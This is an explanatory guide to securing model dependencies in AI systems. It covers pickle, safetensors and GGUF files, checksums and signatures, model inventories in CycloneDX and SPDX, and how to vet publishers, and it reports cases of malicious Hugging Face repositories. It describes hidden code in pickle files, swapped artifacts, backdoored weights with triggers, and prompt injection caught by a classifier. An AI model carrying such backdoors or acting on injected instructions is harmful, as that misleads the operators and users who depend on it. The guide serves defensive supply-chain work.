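# Governing model dependencies in AI systems: sourcing, checksums, signatures, supplier review and scanning

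## What a model dependency is and how it can be attacked

A model dependency is a trained model, or a file needed to run one, that a software system loads but the system's owner did not make. The term comes from software engineering, where a dependency is a library written by someone else that a program needs to work. Organisations take on model dependencies because training from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, and someone has usually already published a suitable model.

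The dependency often enters a system through a single line of code. Transformers is a Python library from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public hub for models. A programmer using it can write:

```
chat = pipeline("text-generation", model="example-lab/chat-7b")
```

The publisher and model are invented, but the line is otherwise ordinary. When it runs, the library contacts the hub, looks up the name, downloads the files currently stored under it, saves a copy to disk and builds the model in memory. The line doesn't specify which version to download. The files come from a folder on the hub called a repository, and for a chat model they usually include the following.

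| Part | What it holds | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, often split over several files | Loads them into memory and computes every output from them |
| Configuration | The model's design and dimensions, such as the number of layers | Builds an empty model of the right shape to receive the weights |
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary and rules for cutting text into pieces | Converts text to numbers on the way in and back to text on the way out |
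| Chat template | A small program that lays out instructions and turns of conversation | Runs it to produce the exact text that the model reads |
| Python code (sometimes) | A model design that the library does not yet include | Runs it on the user's machine, if the programmer has allowed that |

The whole set, released together, is an artifact. People tend to say "the model" when they mean only the weights. This is a bad habit in security work because an attacker can use any item in the table.

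Three of the file formats for weights matter most here. Pickle is Python's own format for storing objects, and a pickle file can run code when a program loads it. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only the numbers and a description of them. GGUF, released in August 2023, packs the weights, tokenizer, chat template and other metadata into one file. People use it mostly to run models on their own machines, often with the weights quantized, meaning stored at lower precision to save memory.

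Pickle files are still common even though safer formats exist. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a repository may hold the same weights both in a format that can run code and in one that cannot. Which copy a system loads depends on the library and its settings.

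### The models inside one system

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A reranker scores how well a candidate passage answers a question. A classifier assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces, called tokens, that all of these models take as input.

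A company assistant that answers questions from internal documents may well use four models, though its owner may think of it as running on one. An embedding model finds fifty passages that look relevant, a reranker picks the best five, a language model writes an answer from them, and a classifier checks the answer before anybody sees it. Each model has its own tokenizer, and the four quite possibly come from four publishers.

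The supply of public models is large and growing quickly. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (theCUBE Research, 2026) reports 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026.

Most models on Hugging Face are hardly used. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, 85.6% of the models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) make up 83% of downloads to date. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same files repeatedly. Still, dependence seems to be heaviest on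 a small number of small models, and a single bad release of one of those would reach many systems.

### Digest, signature, attestation, provenance

Suppose Example Lab has finished training chat-7b and wants its users to be able to check what they download.

The lab first runs each file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a digest, also called a checksum. A SHA-256 digest is 64 hexadecimal characters long, whether the file is a short note or 14 gigabytes of weights. Any change to the input gives an unrelated digest. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function is also collision resistant (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*), which means that it is very hard to find two inputs with the same digest. A user who recomputes the digest and gets the lab's value therefore has the lab's file.

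A matching digest shows only that the user's file corresponds to the digest on the web page. Somebody who can replace the file on a page can often replace the digest printed next to it. The lab therefore lists the digests of all its files in a manifest and signs it with a private key that only the lab holds. Anyone can check this signature with the matching public key. An attacker who wants to pass off a different file now has to take over the download page and also obtain the lab's key, or the identity that the signing system ties to it.

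An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. For example, the lab might state that the model with this digest scored 81% on a named test. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts such statements into three kinds: integrity claims (the model has this digest), provenance claims (the lab made it by process P from inputs I) and property claims, such as the test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

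A signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If Example Lab lies about its test score, its signature on that statement is still valid. CoSAI says users should decide whose statements they trust before they check any signature, and should trust a publisher less if they find that it has made a false statement.

Provenance is the record of who made the artifact, from what and how, and it supports the second kind of claim. For chat-7b, it might show that the lab started from another company's base model, trained it further on two datasets and used a particular version of its training code. The record can be an unsigned paragraph on the model's web page, but then a user has to trust that the page is accurate.

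### Where an attacker can get in

In the position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that the open-model ecosystem carries significant supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. The paper, posted on 28 May 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML that summer, is the best-known general argument that these risks deserve attention.

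In the slides for their paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the supply chains of a software package and a model, and mark the same eight points of attack on both. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the model's source, take over the source repository, have the model trained from modified source, introduce a compromised dependency, tamper with the training process, upload a modified model, take over the model hub, or get the user to load a compromised model. The package diagram is the same except that "build" replaces "train" and a package registry replaces the hub. Machine learning researchers have studied poisoned training data at length, they note, but the attack surface is much wider.

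They explore using Sigstore, a system that open-source developers already use to sign software. They call model signing "a first step towards tamper-evident models", which seems suitably modest. A signature made on the day of publication will expose a later swap on the hub, but not earlier tampering, because a lab will unknowingly sign a model that somebody corrupted during training. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models.

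### Four dangers

The eight points show where an attacker gets in, but an organisation that loads the model is better served by grouping the attacks by what goes wrong on its own machines. This gives four dangers, which need different checks.

One kind of attack hides code in a model file that runs when the file is loaded. For example, a programmer opens a pickle file to try out a classifier, and code in the file sends the machine's cloud passwords to an attacker before the classifier has labelled anything. The model may still work well afterwards, giving the programmer no reason to suspect it. Kellas and colleagues list credential theft among the payloads that researchers have found in pickle files on Hugging Face, along with reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on the victim's computer. They write that nearly all the malicious models on the hub use pickle.

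Substituting one artifact for another is a separate problem. An attacker who takes over Example Lab's account can upload a different chat-7b under the old name, and the next server to start up will fetch it. Gan and Ghodsi consider tampering in transit to or from the hub, on the hub itself, and on the user's own storage. The last is easy to forget. A check at download gives no assurance about the file that a server reads from its disk six months later.

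An attacker also does not have to change the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, changes the wrapper code and metadata around it, and re-uploads the bundle for users who will mistake it for the official release. If those users compare only the digest of the weights, it will match.

An attacker can also alter a model's weights to change its behaviour. For example, a spam filter might keep its usual accuracy on every test but let through any message containing one odd phrase. This is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Gan and Ghodsi also cite research in which a tampered model exposes the private data that its victim later uses to train it further. None of these attacks runs malicious code, and the file format makes no difference, because safetensors stores backdoored weights as faithfully as clean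 ones.

The remaining danger is flaws in the software that reads the file. For example, a GGUF file can declare a vocabulary of a few hundred entries and then supply millions, and a loader that doesn't check for this writes the surplus over neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can use this to take control of the program, even though the file contains no code in the ordinary sense. The lasting fix is to update the loader. Such flaws are probably common around models, since *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language-model projects frequently depend on software packages with known vulnerabilities.

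The four attacks overlap because substitution can deliver any of the other three: hostile code, a backdoor or a file built to break the loader. But a dishonest publisher can deliver any of these without substituting anything, and an honest one can pass on a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, so no single check is enough. Comparing digests catches a swapped file, but not a model that was already bad when it was approved, because its digest will still match. Converting pickle to safetensors removes executable instructions from the weight file but does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

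### Why weights are harder to check than source code

Most tools for controlling dependencies come from software development and rely on someone being able to read the code if necessary. If a library contains a line that accepts the password "letmein" from anyone, a reviewer can find the line and see what it is for. When a new version comes out, a program can show which lines have changed, so the reviewer can read only those.

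Reviewers can't check a model's weights by reading them. A model like chat-7b consists of seven billion numbers, which would take some 220 years to read at one per second. The reader would still learn nothing, because no single number means anything by itself and the model's behaviour comes from all of them together. Comparing versions hardly helps either, because an ordinary round of further training can shift a large share of the numbers slightly, and a malicious change looks the same.

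If someone alters the last binary digit of one weight in a model, the digest changes completely, but probably no test of the model's answers would show a difference. A backdoor also changes the digest, but so does every legitimate update, so a changed digest doesn't show whether the change matters. Testing might show this, but only on the inputs somebody thought to try, and the results of a backdoored model look normal unless a tester happens to hit on the trigger.

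Monitoring a model in use is also slow. CoSAI points out that failures in AI systems are often subtle and that, because the same input can produce different outputs, an operator may have to follow many interactions before seeing a pattern. Failures can also do more harm when the model acts without a person approving each step, as in software agents.

A suspicious user of open-source software can also rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the published file. Doing the same for a model would mean repeating the training, which few users could pay for, and many publishers do not release the data. Even with the data and the money, a second run will often produce slightly different weights, because the order in which parallel processors add up their results affects the rounding. The user could not tell from the weights alone whether tampering had caused the difference.

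## Listing every model a system loads

Every later check needs a list of files, so the first step is to make an inventory. For ordinary libraries, much of this list already exists, because a Python project usually names the packages it needs in one file that the installer reads. Models have no such file by convention, so their names are wherever programmers typed them.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for their main function. In 58.9% of them, the model names appeared only in the source code, and only 21.2% named all their models in documentation or configuration files. Of the 208 projects with several models, only 28 (13.5%) listed them all. Only 12% of the 401 gave a version for any model. There is no obvious reason to expect companies to record their models more thoroughly, though they may.

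### Finding the models

The usual first step is a text search for the calls that load models. In Python these include `from_pretrained`, `pipeline`, `SentenceTransformer`, `torch.hub.load` and `hf_hub_download`. Searching for model names also works, but some of the matching files don't load a model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of nearly 40,000 models and found matches in Python files from 194,674 repositories. They then parsed the files, looked for 8,968 known loading patterns, and found that 167,959 of the repositories, about 86%, loaded a model.

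The loading call often contains a variable, as in `from_pretrained(settings.model)`, so someone has to trace where the model's name is set. Yasmin and colleagues searched for the functions that contained the loading call, then for the functions that called those, and so on for up to six levels. In a pilot on 120 projects, more than 95% of the relevant activity lay within three or four levels. The name may be in a configuration file, an environment variable or a start-up script, so the search has to cover deployment files as well as code. Some names exist only when the program runs, and the researchers had to trace many of these by hand.

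An engineer can find the models a system downloads by starting it in a fresh container with an empty model cache, using every feature and checking what has been downloaded to disk. Hugging Face's Python library makes this fairly easy because it stores each download in a folder named after the repository, with a subfolder named after the commit. The company's network proxy log will show downloads from other places, such as cloud storage or a vendor's website. The engineer can then block outgoing connections, supply only the models on the list and start the system again. Any model that now fails to load is missing from the list. This test covers only the features the engineer tries, so a model for Japanese text may go unnoticed until a customer uploads a Japanese document.

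Libraries also download models that the programmer hasn't named. If a programmer writes `pipeline("sentiment-analysis")` without specifying a model, Transformers downloads a default classifier and prints a warning. Chroma, a database for embeddings, uses a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unless the programmer chooses another. Some document parsers download models for page layout and text recognition the first time they process a PDF. A search of the company's own code won't find these names, so the engineer should run the same search over the installed packages and check each machine-learning library's documentation, or ask its maintainers, to find out what it loads by default.

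The list also needs upkeep. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Models changed between releases in 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as libraries did. Developers tended to add models without removing the old ones, and documented model changes less often than library changes. An old inventory is therefore likely to lack recent additions and include models that are no longer used. Repeating the search at every release will catch most of these changes, but not new files uploaded to the hub under an existing model name, because the project's code stays the same.

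### An example: the document-search assistant

The example here is again the company assistant that runs on four models. The company has cut its documents into 5 million passages of about 500 tokens each and stored one embedding, also called a vector, for each passage. The embedding model and the reranker still narrow these down to five for each question. The classifier now checks those five passages instead of the finished answer. It looks for prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to give the language model instructions. The publishers and file names below are invented.

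| Component | Artifact | Tokenizer | What the company has tied to this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | `fastquants/chat-7b-GGUF`, a 4-bit copy of Example Lab's chat-7b | Inside the GGUF file | Prompts and expected answer format |
| Embedding model | `northfield/embed-base` | Separate file | 5 million stored vectors |
| Reranker | `northfield/rerank-base` | Separate file | Cut-off score of 0.5 |
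| Prompt-injection classifier | `gatehouse/injection-check` | Separate file | Cut-off score of 0.9 |

The embedding model takes the most work to change. Each embedding model maps text to vectors differently, so the distance between a vector from the old version and one from the new version doesn't measure how similar the texts are. If both versions produce vectors of the same length, the database accepts the mixture without an error and returns poor passages. The company has to embed all 5 million passages again, at 500 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens in total. This takes about 14 hours at an assumed 50,000 tokens a second, and nearly six days at 5,000. The company also has to store two sets of vectors during the changeover, and keeping the old set lets the company switch back. With 768 numbers per vector at four bytes each, every set takes about 15 gigabytes.

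Stored vectors can also stop matching new ones when the embedding model's weights stay the same. Many embedding models expect a short prefix before each query or passage, and a small configuration file sets how they combine the vectors for individual tokens. Changing either the prefix or that setting can shift the vectors the model produces.

Replacing the reranker doesn't require rebuilding any stored data, but the old cut-off may no longer work. Suppose the assistant drops passages that score below 0.5, and the old version gives scores between 0 and 1. The new version leaves out the last step of the calculation and returns raw scores, which can be any number. The assistant then drops a passage with a raw score of 0.4, although that corresponds to about 0.6 on the old scale and the passage should be kept. Even when the scale stays the same, a new version may give generally higher or lower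 scores. Somebody has to run it on questions with known good passages and choose the cut-off again.

The classifier needs the same treatment, and small differences matter more because it checks five passages for every question. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless passages, about 1% of questions trigger a false alarm. If a new version flags 2% at the same cut-off, the share rises to nearly 10%, assuming the errors are independent. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through, so the company should measure both rates before choosing one. It should also check the configuration file that defines which output means "injection". If a new version swapped the two labels, the system would block harmless passages and admit hostile ones.

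The company wrote its prompts for the old language model, so replacing that model can cause problems even though this system has no cut-off to reset for it. The new model may not follow an instruction that the old one followed, or it may format its answers in a way that the next piece of software can't read. The GGUF file also holds the tokenizer and chat template, so replacing it may change those too. Even another 4-bit copy of the same chat-7b can behave differently, because conversion tools round the weights in different ways.

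A tokenizer has to match its model exactly, because the model learns in training what each token number stands for. If number 4,217 means "refund" in the model's vocabulary but "river" in the wrong tokenizer's, a question about rivers reaches the model as a question about refunds. If the wrong tokenizer produces a number beyond the end of the model's vocabulary, the program usually crashes. Otherwise, the model processes the wrong input and returns a bad answer with no error message. If the mismatch affects only a few tokens that someone added later, most answers will look fine.

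### What to record

Each model needs a record that identifies its exact files and lists what depends on them. CycloneDX, a widely used format for bills of materials, can hold most of this information.

| Field | What to write down | Place in CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The account that released the files and the organisation behind it | `publisher` |
| Repository and commit | Where the files came from and in which exact version | `purl` |
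| Digest | The SHA-256 digest of every file | `hashes` |
| Format | Safetensors, GGUF, pickle or another | Usually only the file name |
| Licence | Its name and where the full text is | `licenses` |
| Parent model | What the model derives from, with a commit | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` |
| Conversion steps | Further training, format changes and quantization, with tool versions | `pedigree`, under `notes` |
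| Owner | The team that answers for the model | A custom property |
| Systems that use it | Every application that loads it | Each application's own bill of materials |
| Tied settings and data | Cut-off scores, stored vectors, prompts | A custom property |

Security teams tend to concentrate on the first half of the table, because the commit and digest let them pin a version. The owner and the list of systems matter most when a model turns out to be bad and somebody has to decide quickly what to switch off.

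### CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025, when Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) adopted it, and CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026. An entry for the assistant's language model might look like this, with the commits and the digest cut short:

```
{
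  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "chat-7b-Q4_K_M.gguf",
  "publisher": "Fastquants",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/fastquants/chat-7b-GGUF@9d41c07...#chat-7b-Q4_K_M.gguf",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "6b0e5af2..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-lab/chat-7b",
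      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/chat-7b@52fa3b8..."
    }],
    "notes": "Converted to GGUF, 4-bit; tool version not stated"
  },
  "properties": [{ "name": "acme:owner", "value": "search-team" }]
}
```

The `purl` (package URL) gives the hub, repository, commit and file in one line. The missing tool version is typical, because people who publish quantized copies often don't record how they made them.

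This entry is stricter than the official advice. In CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, the sample model entries identify files by commit and omit digests, although the format has a field for them. A commit identifies a version on the hub, but it doesn't help someone identify an unlabelled file found on a server. The guide's example of a fine-tuned model also names the parent model without its commit, so a reader can't tell which version was fine-tuned.

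The guide says little about tokenizers and chat templates. It records Qwen-7B's chat template only as "ChatML", the name of a common layout, so somebody could rewrite the template and the label would still look right. For tokenizers, CycloneDX's own list of properties specifies a true or false value, but the guide's example gives the name of a Python class, so two tools may well read the field differently. The guide also describes a better method, which is to list every file in the repository as a component and mark the list as complete. Each tokenizer file for the assistant's embedding model, reranker and classifier then has its own entry, to which the company can add a digest.

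SPDX, the other main format, belongs to the Linux Foundation. It treats a model as a software package with extra fields for details such as training, limitations and energy use. It connects packages, files and datasets through typed relationships, such as "trained on". *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) counts 76 relationship types in the release candidate, up from 59. This structure suits questions about many models at once, such as which of them used a certain dataset. SPDX's *AI* profile usefully requires every model to have a "concluded" licence, which is the one the record's author believes applies after looking into it. Version 3.0.1 has no dedicated field for a tokenizer or a chat template, so the record's author has to add them as separate files and link them to the model.

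Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX has a standard field for the company's cut-off scores or for the vectors it made with a given embedding model. It probably makes sense for the company to keep the inventory in its own database and produce files in either format when a customer or regulator wants one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have issued a list of minimum elements for such files, which the law firm Morgan Lewis describes as voluntary in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). According to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, the list has seven groups, which cover the document, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

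### How much the hub's metadata can supply

Filling in these records by hand is slow, so several tools fill them in with data from the hub. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average record scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the records are, because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that the generator fills in itself. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

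| Information | Share of the 97,940 records that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero for intended use probably comes from the tool, since many publishers do describe intended use on a model's web page, the model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The figures for licences and datasets are more believable, but they may be better than the hub's average because the study excluded rarely downloaded models. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that the licence field was empty for more than half of 317,133 language models.

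Even a filled-in licence field may not be enough to rely on. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and notices. Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text with only 4.2% of the 4,077 models that carried such a label. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms by putting the result under a permissive licence. The company should therefore read chat-7b's own licence before it relies on the label on Fastquants' copy.

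Information about parent models is even scarcer. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the hub's field for the parent model is optional and unverified, and they cite research in which over 60% of models documented no parent at all. The text of the model card sometimes supplies the missing name. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested the very simple method of collecting the model names in a card in the order they appear. The correct parent was among those names in 54.3% of 2,055 cases, nearly always as the first. A model's configuration file also sometimes still contains the name of the model that the publisher started from. The card and the configuration file are both worth checking, but either can be out of date or copied from somewhere else.

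Comparing weights can also show which model another was built from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they agree. In a test of only 15 models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it raised no false alarms. It can't detect that a model was trained to imitate another model's answers, because the two share no weights.

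Even when a model's parent is recorded correctly, that parent may itself derive from another model. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them, and found that 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Tracing the assistant's language model only to its parent, chat-7b, would miss the base model that Example Lab trained further to make chat-7b. That base model could be the source of a backdoor or a licence restriction.

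The company can compute the digests, identify the formats and read the commit from its own download. For the licence, parent model and conversion steps, it usually has to rely on what the publisher says. It helps to mark in the inventory which entries somebody has checked and which were copied from the hub, because a year later they will otherwise all look equally reliable.

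## Choosing publishers and reviewing their security

An inventory shows which files a system loads and which accounts they came from. The company then has to decide whether those are the right accounts and whether the people behind them protect their work well enough. Sometimes it will replace a working file with the same model from a better source.

### Where to get a model

Most popular models are available from several places. Example Lab publishes the original chat-7b on its Hugging Face account, and Fastquants publishes the 4-bit copy that the document-search assistant loads. A cloud company might list chat-7b in its model catalogue. The lab or another firm might run it as a hosted API, a service that receives text over the internet and returns the model's answer.

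| Source | Whom the company has to trust | What it can inspect | Usual drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own account | The maker and the hub | Every file | The format may not suit the system |
| A third-party conversion | The maker, the converter and the hub | Every file, but not how the converter made it | The converter may be one anonymous person |
| A cloud catalogue | The maker and the cloud company | Sometimes the files, sometimes only a version name | The copy may lag behind the maker's |
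| A hosted API | The operator, and the maker if that is someone else | Only the answers | The operator can change or retire the model |

The maker's own account is usually the best choice, because the fewest people handle the files between the training run and the server. If the files are in the wrong format, the company can convert them itself. For chat-7b, an engineer would download the 14 gigabytes of original weights and run the conversion tool from llama.cpp, the open-source program behind most use of GGUF. The conversion is quick, and the engineer can record the tool version that was missing from the inventory. The company has to repeat the conversion at every update, but it no longer needs to trust Fastquants.

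One advantage of a cloud catalogue is that the company already has a contract with the provider and can ask it about the models. It should ask whether the provider keeps its own copy of the files, whether anyone has scanned them, and who is responsible if a model turns out to be bad. Some catalogues include models taken from Hugging Face, and the terms often leave third-party models at the customer's risk. A listing therefore doesn't show that the provider has reviewed the model.

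When a company uses a model through a hosted API, it has no model file to check, so most of the technical checks don't apply. There is also no risk of a hostile model file running code on its machines. But the company's documents leave its network with each question, and the company has to trust the operator about which model is answering.

### Who is behind an account

Anybody can open an account on a public hub under any name that isn't taken and upload a model. In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository that posed as a model OpenAI had released. HiddenLayer reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The one important difference was an instruction to download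 the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The attacker named one function in the script `_verify_checksum_integrity`. The function turned off a security check on the web connection and downloaded the attacker's next command, without verifying anything. To a reader skimming the code, its name would have looked like a sign of care.

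The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had usernames made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fit neither pattern.

A second campaign began in September 2026. The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts, all posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. The attacker was after servers with graphics processors, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The malicious code ran if the server's owner had switched on `trust_remote_code`, which lets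 Transformers run Python files from a repository. It installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker a command line on the server.

The most popular of these repositories, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October but contained no model, so the count doesn't represent satisfied users. Pluto's researchers also warn against reading it as a count of infected servers. They estimate that the attacker earned about $5,000 in the main wallet, which suggests that the miner did not run on many machines for long.

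Download counts are poor evidence that a publisher is trustworthy because a hub counts file requests, which anyone can automate. Likes and trending positions are no better if an attacker can open a few hundred accounts. A low download count is slightly more informative. If a model presented as a famous laboratory's release has only forty downloads after a month, it warrants further checking.

Better evidence comes from a source the organisation is already known to control. An engineer can find the model's announcement on the organisation's own website and follow the link to the hub. A link from OpenAI's site to a hub account is evidence that the account is OpenAI's, but a link in the other direction proves nothing, as the copied model card showed. Links from the organisation's established GitHub projects work the same way. Hugging Face also marks some organisations as verified, which is useful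 support but only as reliable as the hub's checks. A valid signature on the release ties the files to a key or identity, but the company still needs to know whose it is.

None of this helps much with Fastquants, which may have no organisation behind it. If the company confirms that the account is the real Fastquants, it learns only that the same stranger has been uploading files for some time. Attackers know that people download conversions from strangers. Besides the fake OpenAI model, HiddenLayer found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical malicious script, and five had "GGUF" in their names.

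Evidence of who runs an account can also become outdated, because someone may take over the account or register a name its former owner abandoned. The inventory should therefore record when someone last confirmed who was running each account.

Some companies wait a week or two before adopting a new release, so that others find any problems first. This would have kept out the fake OpenAI repository, because Hugging Face removed it quickly. It would have worked less well against the Qwen2 campaign, in which 19 more repositories appeared within days after Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the first accounts in response to complaints. One copy of the main fake was still available when Antipov's report came out at the end of October.

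### The hub as a supplier

An organisation that downloads from Hugging Face depends on it as it does on any other supplier, even if it pays nothing. The hub stores the files, controls account logins and determines which version the library treats as current. Someone with enough access to the hub could replace a model without using the publisher's account.

Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, acknowledged unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications (Spaces), and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. At that point it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it advised users to replace their access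 tokens.

The finding of "no evidence of tampering" with public models is reassuring, but it does not prove that none took place. Companies that had recorded their models' digests before July could check their own files by downloading the same commits again and comparing the digests, while others had to rely on the hub's investigation.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, its chief executive announced on 3 September 2026 (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. In early December the deal was therefore not yet due to close, although some news coverage already describes it as a purchase.

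Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every maker, and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. He also describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models there. Nvidia will therefore run the main model hub and supply many of its models. This isn't a security flaw, and Nvidia's money may well improve the hub's security. But Huang made his promises in a blog post, not a contract, and Nvidia could change prices, download limits or retention rules. A company that keeps its own copies of approved models can continue to run them if that happens.

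A model's presence on the hub is also not a form of approval, and Hugging Face enforces its content policy too unevenly for buyers to infer much from it. The policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company removed a model marketed for offensive hacking in early October, while others with similar descriptions were still available in November. The company did not answer his questions about the difference.

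Hugging Face can't warn everyone who downloaded a model it later removes as malicious, because people can download most public models without logging in. A company that uses models from the hub has to watch for removals itself and check them against its inventory.

### What to ask a publisher

Six questions cover most of what matters for a model, though supplier questionnaires in large companies can run to hundreds, most of them about the supplier's offices and staff. Each of the six should ask for evidence, because almost every supplier will answer yes to "Do you protect your signing keys?"

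| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What to fall back on without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish a release, and how do you protect the accounts and signing keys? | A list of roles with release rights, enforced two-step login, keys held in hardware or a signing service, a second person's approval for each release | Upload history, signed releases if there are any, a fixed version |
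| Where did the training data come from? | Datasets with versions and licences, filtering steps, the parent model and its commit | Model card, research paper, any summary the law requires, tests of the model |
| How can people report a vulnerability? | A security contact, a promised response time, past advisories | The repository's discussion page, a replacement model kept ready |
| How will you tell us about changes? | A notice period in the contract, version numbers, a log of changes | Automatic alerts for new commits, with no automatic updates |
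| What security incidents have you had? | Dated accounts with affected versions and the repairs made | News searches, reports from security firms, notices from the hub |
| Who outside your organisation has tested this model? | The full report, naming the tester, the exact version and who paid | Published independent tests, the company's own tests |

Reviewers also need to check what each piece of evidence covers. A vendor may offer a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes and tests a company's security controls. This can be good evidence about the security of release accounts, but only if the audit covered the systems that train and publish models, not just the vendor's customer website. Likewise, a March safety test of chat-7b is weak evidence about a version released in June, and its results may not hold for somebody else's 4-bit copy.

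A publisher that reports no security incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them. A detailed account of one past incident, with the affected versions and the date of the fix, gives a reviewer more evidence than a report of none. If companies penalise publishers for every incident they disclose, publishers will tend to leave the question blank.

The assistant depends on three publishers besides Example Lab, and they don't all need equal attention. Northfield made both the embedding model and the reranker, so one stolen password could affect two steps of the search. Gatehouse made the classifier that is supposed to stop hostile instructions, so a bad release would disable a security control. A reviewer might start with Gatehouse, since that failure would be the hardest to notice.

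### Publishers with no contract

An open-weight publisher lets anyone download its weights and usually has no contract with its users beyond a licence. Under both Apache 2.0 and MIT, the publisher provides the work "as is", without warranty. The company can send Northfield its six questions, but Northfield doesn't have to reply, and the company would have little remedy if a reply were false.

Some large companies also use models without a commercial agreement with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese open-weight models. A November 2026 report by two US House committees found that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

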